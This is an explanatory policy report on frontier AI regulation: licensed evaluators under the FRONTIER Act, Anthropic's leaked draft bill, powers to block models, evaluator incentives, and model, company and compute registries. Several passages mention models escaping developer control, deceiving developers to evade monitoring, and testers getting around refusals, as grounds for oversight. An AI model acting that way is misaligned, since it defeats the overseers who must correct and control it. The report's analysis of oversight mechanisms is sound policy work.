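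Licensed evaluators examine only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Their task is harder because they must judge whether the framework, the company's management and its safeguards are good enough. They also examine models that the company uses internally, which a licence for releasing models would not cover.

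An evaluator applies for a licence by submitting a plan to the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department. The plan sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will get developers to fix problems and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this better than writing technical standards into law, because the methods can change without a new statute.

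The bill sets a very general standard of safety. The developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, a model with expected benefits of $30 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm has an expected harm of $10 billion, so on a simple reading it passes. People who would hardly benefit from the model might reject that gamble. The evaluator would also have to estimate the benefits, which laboratory tests do not measure.

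The evaluator sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the evaluator then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator must file another report within seven days.

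A developer that withholds documents or skips a report faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, but the Commerce Department's regulations must cover circumstances in which corrective action is mandatory. A developer also doesn't have to wait for a favourable report before releasing a model. If an evaluator found the safeguards poor but saw no immediate danger, the model could stay on sale.

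Some companies already give outside evaluators access voluntarily. Anthropic has given a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of employees. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators a legal right of access to records, staff and systems, so a company could not end their access after a disagreement.

Illinois has gone further than Congress. Its law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and the disclosure laws of California and New York.

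### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework that called for independent safety tests. It also urged Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The company then turned its ideas into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October.

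Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft requires outside evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators would certify their own competence and that the department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

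Registration would at least let the government know who the evaluators are. It could also let new evaluators start work quickly, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives very large developers a year after the first suitable evaluator gets its licence. Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in other areas, including companies' security and the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

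The two texts differ most in what happens before and after an evaluator finds a danger.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may evaluate** | Organisations with a federal licence | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| **Who pays** | The developer hires the evaluator; regulations must address conflicts of interest | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
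| **Routine reports** | At least every six months | Periodic evaluations |
| **Evaluator's warning of imminent danger** | Within 72 hours of concluding that the danger exists | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
| **Developer's report of a serious incident** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| **Who can block a model** | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the department asks |
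| **What the department must show** | An imminent catastrophic risk, in the Secretary's own judgement at first | A foreseeable, imminent risk, to a judge who owes the department no deference |
| **When a court is involved** | After a final order | Before any order |

The two 72-hour deadlines start at different times. Suppose an assessment takes ten weeks, and in the second week the evaluator discovers that a model can get around its developer's controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must warn the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that the danger is imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays its wording, the 72 hours begin when the assessment is complete, so the evaluator could wait another two months and still comply.

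### Blocking a model

Both texts allow intervention only if there is a risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In Anthropic's draft, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as serious crimes, such as theft, that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. But it counts only harm from a single incident, so a model that might carry out a hundred separate thefts of $50 million each would not qualify on that ground, although the total loss would be $5 billion.

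陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, observes that no publicly disclosed AI accident has reached the draft's threshold. Officials could still use the power, because both texts refer to the risk of such harm, not past harm. But they would have to persuade others with forecasts and test results, since they would have no comparable disaster to point to.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce block a model before a hearing. Suppose an evaluator warns the Secretary on 4 March about a model that seems able to plan a devastating cyberattack. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The Secretary can then issue the order the same day, based on a preliminary judgement, and can ban even internal use. The developer has until 14 March to request a hearing. The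 Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

The provisional order expires on 18 April at the latest. To keep the model offline, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons by then. The final order lasts 90 days and is renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding. Apart from constitutional claims, the developer can challenge the decision in court only after the final order. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A company that defies an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who do so wilfully face up to ten years in prison.

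An order also applies to modified versions of the model and, unless the order provides otherwise, to later models that learned substantially from its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. It could not recall an open-weight model's weights once other people had downloaded them.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model. According to 陈, the case would go to the federal district court in Washington. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

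This omission could affect the result. Let p be the probability that the model causes a disaster while the case is pending, H the cost of the disaster and C the cost of suspending the model. If the government cared only about expected costs, it would suspend the model whenever pH exceeded C. With H at $50 billion and C at $2 billion, a probability above 4% would be enough. A judge who looked only at C would have a reason to refuse the suspension. So would a judge who required proof that a disaster was more likely than not, although the draft requires only a risk of one.

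Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse and that courts should "apply a meaningful standard", but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers.

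Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents and chemical leaks do ordinary amounts of damage, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. He wants the government to block a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards. He notes that under the workplace safety law, the authorities can ask a court for a temporary order without notifying the employer. A judge can therefore review the case before any order is issued and still decide quickly, if the law allows provisional decisions on incomplete evidence.

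The fear that officials would abuse a power to block models has some basis. The administration had already cut off public access to one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5, in a way that Mowshowitz, who favours such a power, calls "terrible". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported in June that Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who issued a provisional order would also decide the developer's first appeal. An official with a grudge against a company could therefore keep its model offline for six weeks before a court could consider whether the danger was real.

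Both texts would restrict such informal interventions. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft, no other agency or official could suspend a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, although some critics treat the restriction as peculiar to Anthropic. Under the Act, anyone in the federal government, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's procedure. The texts differ at state level, as Hashim points out, because Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on such grounds.

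Hashim expects both texts to override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, including the Illinois audits. Cimino conceded that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough". He promised to revise it so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which Anthropic had taken from California law. He promised only further discussion of the blocking standard.

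### When developers pay their evaluators

Under both texts, a developer can choose its evaluator. A strict evaluator may delay a profitable model, so the developer has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Banning fees that depend on the result does not remove this problem, because an evaluator who is paid the same whatever it reports can still fear that an unfavourable report will lead the developer to hire someone else next year.

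Financial auditors have long worked under the same pressure. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts that Andersen's audits had not exposed. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors' work, but companies still pay for their own audits.

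Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Moody's gave its highest rating to many mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and 83% of those that received it in 2006 were later downgraded, according to the report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). The fees contributed to the bad ratings, but so did the agencies' models, which badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. An AI evaluator could have both problems if it used an unreliable test that also gave its client the result it wanted.

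*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) gives more direct evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The reform made such false reports about 80% less likely, and the factories cut their pollution.

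The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of assignment. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than the adequacy of a company's safeguards. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to let the government choose the evaluator and pay from a fund that developers finance. Neither bill does this, but the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check an evaluator's findings, similar to the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

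In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain complex securities, but the final law sent the idea to the Securities and Exchange Commission for study, and the commission never introduced such a system. If AI evaluators were assigned this way, a developer might get one that doesn't understand its technology. Assignment would also largely remove the competition that Hadfield and Clark hoped for, since evaluators would have less reason to improve if they received clients regardless of the quality of their work.

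The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of withdrawing an evaluator's licence. The grounds include loss of independence, outdated methods and failure to follow the approved plan. An evaluator can also lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This gives evaluators a strong reason to report problems. It may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

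The threat works better when an evaluator has more clients. Suppose an evaluator has k clients who pay equal fees. If it gives a client an unfavourable report, it has a probability r of losing that client. If it gives a falsely favourable report, it has a probability q of losing its licence, and with it all k clients. An evaluator that cares only about fees will report honestly when qk is greater than r. If r is 40%, q must be above 8% for an evaluator with five clients, and above 40% for an evaluator with one. Few companies would meet the bill's thresholds for very large developers, so an evaluator might well have only one or two such clients.

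The FRONTIER Act almost completely prevents victims from suing a careless evaluator. A licensed evaluator is immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it has assessed, except when its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Nobody could therefore sue over property damage alone, even if the evaluator's report was dishonest. Victims must prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter test than in most civil cases, and an evaluator that followed the rules cannot be guilty of it.

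Without some protection from liability, few organisations might be willing to evaluate models. An evaluator that earns $30 million a year could not pay for a $1 billion disaster and might not find an insurer. But the immunity goes further than this problem requires. Congress could instead make careless evaluators liable up to a fixed multiple of their fees, which would penalise carelessness without bankrupting an evaluator over one mistake.

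If victims cannot sue, the government has to be willing to withdraw evaluators' licences, which is difficult when there are few evaluators. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large firms to audit most of the biggest companies, and losing another would have left some companies with very little choice of auditor. AI evaluation could reach this level of concentration sooner. If only two organisations had enough experts to examine a frontier developer, withdrawing one licence would give the other organisation every client, and developers would have nobody they could lawfully hire if both lost their licences.

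## Registering models and their developers

A government that registers AI models learns who is building what and whom to contact when something goes wrong. It does not need to employ evaluators or agree on how safe a model must be, but it gives up the power to refuse or delay a model.

### A registry for the largest models

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly published an influential plan for such a register, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Hadfield also co-wrote the proposal for regulatory markets, Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and O'Reilly heads a technical publishing company. They complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, although stockbrokers and laboratories that handle dangerous germs already had to register.

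Under one registration proposal, developers would describe to a secure government office any model at least slightly more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The description would cover the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would not hand over the model or the data files, and officials would keep trade secrets confidential. A developer that filed deceptive information would at least lose its registration.

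In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that the threshold marks the point beyond which the state no longer knows which models exist, so it should move as models improve. It was not an estimate of where models become dangerous. She calls the goal "legibility", a term from James Scott, who used it for what early states gained by mapping land and giving people official surnames, which made both easier to tax.

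The plan would also make it illegal to use an unregistered model. Hadfield compares this to employers' duty to check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. A bank that wanted a chatbot for its customers would have to ask the supplier for proof of registration. A supplier without that proof would lose the sale, even if it was based abroad and unknown to inspectors.

### What a developer would file

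McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a detailed design, with Hadfield as one of the authors. A model would qualify by passing any one of four thresholds:

- training with at least 10²⁶ operations
- training on at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are small pieces of data such as a word or part of one
- using at least 10¹² parameters at a time when it runs
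- training with at least 10²³ operations, if the model specialises in a dangerous field or has shown that it makes work there easier. The fields include biological weapons and cyberattacks.

McKernon and colleagues chose these example figures to exclude every model released before 2024. The fourth threshold would cover far more models now, because it requires only a thousandth of the computing that the first does, and many general-purpose models can help with a cyberattack. Developers can check the other three thresholds from their own records, but they might not know whether a model meets the fourth until they test it.

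The developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration earlier, as with new drugs, which companies must register before clinical trials. They rejected this for now because developers abandon many experiments and cannot describe a model's abilities until it is finished.

The entry below, for an invented model, contains the main facts they would require.

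| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Developer** | Marlow Systems Inc., Seattle; tax number; emergency telephone number |
| **Model** | Heron 3, first member of the Heron 3 family; on sale since 2 March |
| **Openness** | Weights, training data and code all closed |
| **Size** | 4 trillion parameters, of which 500 billion are active at a time |
| **Training compute** | 3 × 10²⁶ operations, including later training |
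| **Training data** | 8 × 10¹³ tokens of text and labelled images; no biological data |
| **Architecture** | Transformer with 120 layers; can search outside documents |
| **Hardware** | Clusters performing 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, rented from one named cloud company |
| **Security** | Level 3 on a published five-level scale for protecting weights |
| **Tests** | Broke into 31 of 50 practice networks; gave no measurable help with growing dangerous viruses; outside testers found four ways around its refusals |
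| **Purpose** | General assistant, mainly for office work and programming |
| **Monitoring** | Software scans requests for misuse; staff review serious cases within a day |

An official could check some of these figures against each other. As a rule of thumb, initial training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations for Heron 3. The remaining fifth of the total is a believable amount for later training. If Marlow had filed a total of 3 × 10²⁵, the official would have had a reason to contact the company. The official could also use the hardware figure to estimate roughly how soon to expect a successor. If the clusters run at 40% of full speed, Marlow could train another model of this size in about six weeks.

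The official would not learn whether Heron 3 was safe. McKernon and colleagues would require developers to share their test results but would not require any particular tests, because they considered the science of testing too immature. The official could not fairly compare Marlow with a rival that used easier practice networks, and a rival that ran no tests would have no results to share.

The entry also omits the data centres' locations, which saboteurs might use, and the sources of the training data, which companies would strongly resist disclosing. Hadfield would ask for those sources. The official would not learn about Heron 4 under either plan, though Marlow's staff might already be using it to write code. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can escape or be stolen before release, and think governments should eventually get information while models are still being developed.

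### Updates and new versions

Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They could group similar models in a family and file full details only for the most capable ones. A new version would need a complete entry if it exceeded the family's previous best by 20% in size, training compute or training data; otherwise, developers would only have to give its name.

If Marlow used 13% more compute to train Heron 3.1, for example, it would file only the name. But the rule, read literally, compares each version with the best one so far. Five successive increases of 15% would therefore double the training compute without Marlow ever filing a complete entry (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). Regulators could close this gap by comparing each version with the last one that had a complete entry. As a further check, Marlow would have to start a new family for any model it released more than two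 years after first registering Heron 3.

To stop developers from putting all their models in one family, McKernon and colleagues would hold the whole family to the strictest rule that any member triggered. If one version of Heron 3 needed stronger security because of its hacking skills, a small version for summarising e-mails would need it too. Marlow would then have a good reason to register the small version separately.

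A register of models would be of little use to someone harmed by one of the million programs that might be running on Heron 3, so Hadfield proposes a second register, for AI agents. For example, an agent might order $40,000 worth of furniture from a workshop and never pay. The workshop could use the register to find the person or company responsible and where to send legal papers, as creditors already can with companies.

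### New York and California

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers in the United States to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of certain safety tests. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. The country had no registration scheme for AI models when Hadfield wrote her 2026 paper.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has since created a register of companies. Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New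 York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

If Marlow were a large developer with models in New York, its disclosure statement would contain little more than the first row of the table, and nothing about Heron 3. A privately held company must also name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years. A listed company only has to name owners of at least half, and many have no such owner.

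Officials learn about models through the Act's other duties. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a frontier model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any such assessment of models they use internally, normally every three months. These confidential summaries will give New York's officials some information about the stage that McKernon and colleagues left out.

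Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. If lives are in immediate danger, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over the model, counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to tell the state about stolen weights until someone was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

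California's SB 53 has no register. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California gives developers 15 days to report incidents, or 24 hours if the incidents put lives in immediate danger. Illinois also requires outside audits from 2028.

### The European Union's two lists

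The European Union's AI Act creates a list of models and a separate database of uses. Under Articles 51 and 52, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, the Commission may hear of a model before its training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

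The notification can be short, but providers must also keep technical documents describing the model's architecture, size, training data and training compute, and hand them over if the Commission's AI Office asks. Officials can therefore obtain much of the information in Heron 3's entry without storing it for every model.

The database covers systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory, although providers must also state each system's purpose. The public will be able to see most of it, but not the entries on policing and migration. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

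| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU: models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The same; only large developers register | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | A listed use, such as hiring |
| **Public list** | None | Companies | Models | Systems, with exceptions |
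| **Deadline for registering** | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Two weeks | Before sale or use |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1,000 a day for not registering; for other violations, $1 million the first time and $3 million after that | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| **In effect from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | December 2027 |

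New York's daily penalty is small for the companies it covers. A year without registering would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest large developer. The attorney general might also be able to seek the higher penalties, which apply when a large developer fails to submit a required document. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

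### Registering companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) supports New York's choice to register companies. It argues that the law should apply to developers based on what they spend, regardless of the properties of any one model. For example, it suggests covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current year.

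Proponents of registering companies rather than models mainly argue that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming, but it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a register that used this threshold alone would have missed it. A register of companies would have included OpenAI regardless of which models it released.

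Companies are also easier to tell apart than models. Developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to new tools, so a register of models needs a rule, such as the 20% rule, for when the result is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a company to report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found. The company would also have to disclose major decisions likely to create such capabilities or a severe risk, whether or not it considered the result a new model.

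Some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method that would let a hostile government build its own models. A company might have one model that can carry out long projects but contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker one that does. Each might be fairly harmless until someone used them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight. This rarely happens to a drug after it leaves the factory.

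They also warn that a law covering only models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. McKernon and colleagues' fourth threshold has this problem. Marlow could avoid registering a small model by never testing whether it could break into networks.

A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that this tactic would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms. New York counts affiliates' revenue to prevent this kind of evasion.

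A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities will spread to developers who spend too little to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. GLM 5.3, the smaller open-weight model that produced working attacks on Firefox, is already an example of the problem. A register of big spenders would still be useful, because the newest dangers will probably appear in their models first, but it would not include everyone who can cause serious harm.

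New York combines the two approaches by requiring a company to register only if it passes both the compute and revenue thresholds. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors but not yet sold anything would not have to register, even if it was training the world's most capable model. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the Act's civil penalties for not reporting them apply only to large developers. The $1 billion spending rule would cover this start-up.

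Buyers, however, need a list of models if they have to check what they are using. A company could register once and list every model it offers, dividing them up as it sees fit. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a similar approach for the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Developers would need an up-to-date document covering each public model, but they could decide whether to write one document or several.

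### Staff to read the filings

A register is of little use if nobody reads it. New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office must review every incident report from a developer and can pass reports on to other authorities. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review those reports. It has no power to stop a model, and its first annual report is not due until 2028.

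The office's workload should be manageable. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. If each sent a quarterly summary of its internal risks, the office would receive 20 to 40 a year, which a few well-qualified people could study carefully. The registered companies will share the office's running costs. EconoTimes reports that on 17 November the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit.

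Hadfield expects officials to gain expertise from running a register, as well as information, and calls it a possible "seed crystal" for later agencies. It is too early to tell whether this will happen in New York. It depends on whether the office can keep its experts, who could earn far more at the companies whose reports they read.

States could also share the work of reviewing safety reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. An expert in one state could then spot something that officials in another had missed. But each additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

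### Trade secrets and dangerous information

McKernon and colleagues treat leaks as a serious risk, citing the theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office, discovered in 2015. Their main protection is to collect less information. Developers would describe a model's architecture in enough detail for an expert to tell it apart from others, but not enough to copy it. The public could see only whether a model was registered.

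New York exempts incident reports from public records requests and lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. A company must describe and justify each removal as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

It is harder to protect test results by leaving them out of the register. Heron 3's success in breaking into 31 of 50 practice networks may be the most useful fact in its entry, but a thief who read it would learn that the weights were worth stealing. If the developer left this result out, the official would know the model's size but have little idea of what it could do. The locations of data centres need much less protection, since anyone with satellite images can find the largest ones.

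### Developers who stay out

Hadfield and colleagues accept that criminals will not register their models. They even count this as an advantage, because a developer who avoids such a simple duty may deserve closer police scrutiny. That helps only if the police find out about the model some other way.

The duty on buyers would pressure developers who want business customers. McKernon and colleagues suggest fining companies that use unregistered models, but they see little point in prosecuting ordinary users. They would also fine developers, for example by charging them a percentage of their turnover. New York's law does not require buyers to check anything.

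Open-weight models are the most difficult case. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own use should have to check that the model is registered. She thought the question was not yet pressing because open-weight models were much smaller than GPT-4 and fell below the proposed threshold. That assumption no longer holds now that there are open-weight models as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3. If businesses had to check, Moonshot might register Kimi to keep banks and hospitals as users, but neither this rule nor a licence would stop criminals from downloading it.

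### From a register to a licence

Companies may suspect that a register will lead to stricter regulation, and its supporters have given them some reason to. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing where policymakers see a need for it. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licences and compulsory off-switches among the measures it would make possible.

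Hadfield's later version is close to a licence. If one developer discovered a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the affected models. Every business has to check that a model is registered, perhaps each time it sends the model a request, so sales would stop almost immediately. Marlow could start selling Heron 3 without permission, but the government could still take it off the market. The authority would then need much of what a licensing authority needs, including a standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous and a way for the developer to appeal.

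A legislature that only wants information can leave this power out, or limit it to false filings. New York's Act allows the office to add reporting requirements by regulation, but does not authorise it to suspend a registration or to refuse or withdraw permission for a model. The state may go further later. Spangler reports that Hochul said it could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". But a register could also weaken the case for licences, if several years of honest filings showed that the dangers were smaller than people feared.

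Buyers might also mistake registration for approval. McKernon and colleagues would let developers display a logo or "stamp of approval" to show that a model is registered. A hospital might take the stamp to mean that officials had found the model safe, when they had checked only that the developer had filed the required facts. A plain registration number would let the hospital confirm that the model is on the register, with less risk of misunderstanding.

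## Registering computing power

A register of models contains only what developers file, and an official who suspects a gap has little to check it against. The hardware could provide a check, because developers train every large model on chips that somebody made, sold, housed and powered. Other companies therefore know something about each training run.

### Why hardware

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control computing hardware more easily than the data and algorithms that also go into AI. Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. Officials can count chips and look up how fast they are. Whoever has a chip can refuse to let others use it, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm after publishing it. (In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict an encryption method called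 RSA.)

There are also few suppliers. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. A government could start tracing the chips by asking a handful of companies where they went.

A chip register largely deals with the small footprint that worried Scherer, at least for frontier models, because developers must obtain many chips before they can train one. It is less effective against secrecy. The number of chips a company has limits how large a model it can train in a year, but officials cannot tell from that number whether the company trained one or what the model can do. A finished model also needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so the register would rarely help officials trace copies of it.

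The register could leave out ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

### From chips to training compute

The rule of thumb used to estimate Heron 3's training compute depends only on the model's number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D). For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is roughly 6ND.

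A model with 10¹² parameters trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both the American threshold of 10²⁶ and the European Union's 10²⁵. As with Heron 3, only active parameters count. If a tenth were active, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, still above the European threshold but far below the American one.

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sastry and colleagues assume that training runs at 30% of that speed. At that rate, a company with 40,000 H100s could finish the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 116 days, while a company with 400 would need almost 32 years. An official who knows how many chips each company has can therefore tell which ones could train such a model soon.

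### Records of chips and data centres

Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register of AI chips. Makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip, and each chip would carry a unique identifier. The identifier might be based on tiny physical irregularities that differ in every chip and are very hard to copy. If the register showed that a company had bought 40,000 chips but an auditor found only 31,000 in its data centre, the company would have to explain where the other 9,000 went.

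Sastry and colleagues think a factory is unlikely to make unregistered chips in secret, because advanced chip factories are so hard to build that officials would have few to watch, and officials could compare each factory's output with the materials it buys. Chips sold before the register begins would be a bigger gap. The New Carlisle site alone has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, so a useful register would have to start with an inventory of existing chips.

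Governments can also register data centres. Besides reports on models, President Biden's order of October 2023 (Executive Order 14110) required companies to report the location and total computing power of any very large cluster they owned or were acquiring. A cluster qualified if it was in a single data centre, had very fast links between its chips and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. About 100,000 H100 chips have that capacity, and at 30% of full speed they could perform 10²⁶ operations in 39 days.

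Such reports would be more accurate than estimates from satellite images, and could settle disagreements like the one over which site first reached a gigawatt. But the owner of a data centre often rents it to others, so officials would still not know who was using the chips.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

Most developers train their models on rented chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the companies renting out the chips, mainly large cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, check who their biggest customers are. Banks already make such checks to prevent money laundering.

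A provider would start the checks before a customer's total use reached a compute threshold. It would collect the company's registration papers and tax number, and the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of its owners and key staff. It would verify these details against official records and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report customers who matched a government risk profile, for example because their funding was unclear or they wanted far more computing than leading models needed.

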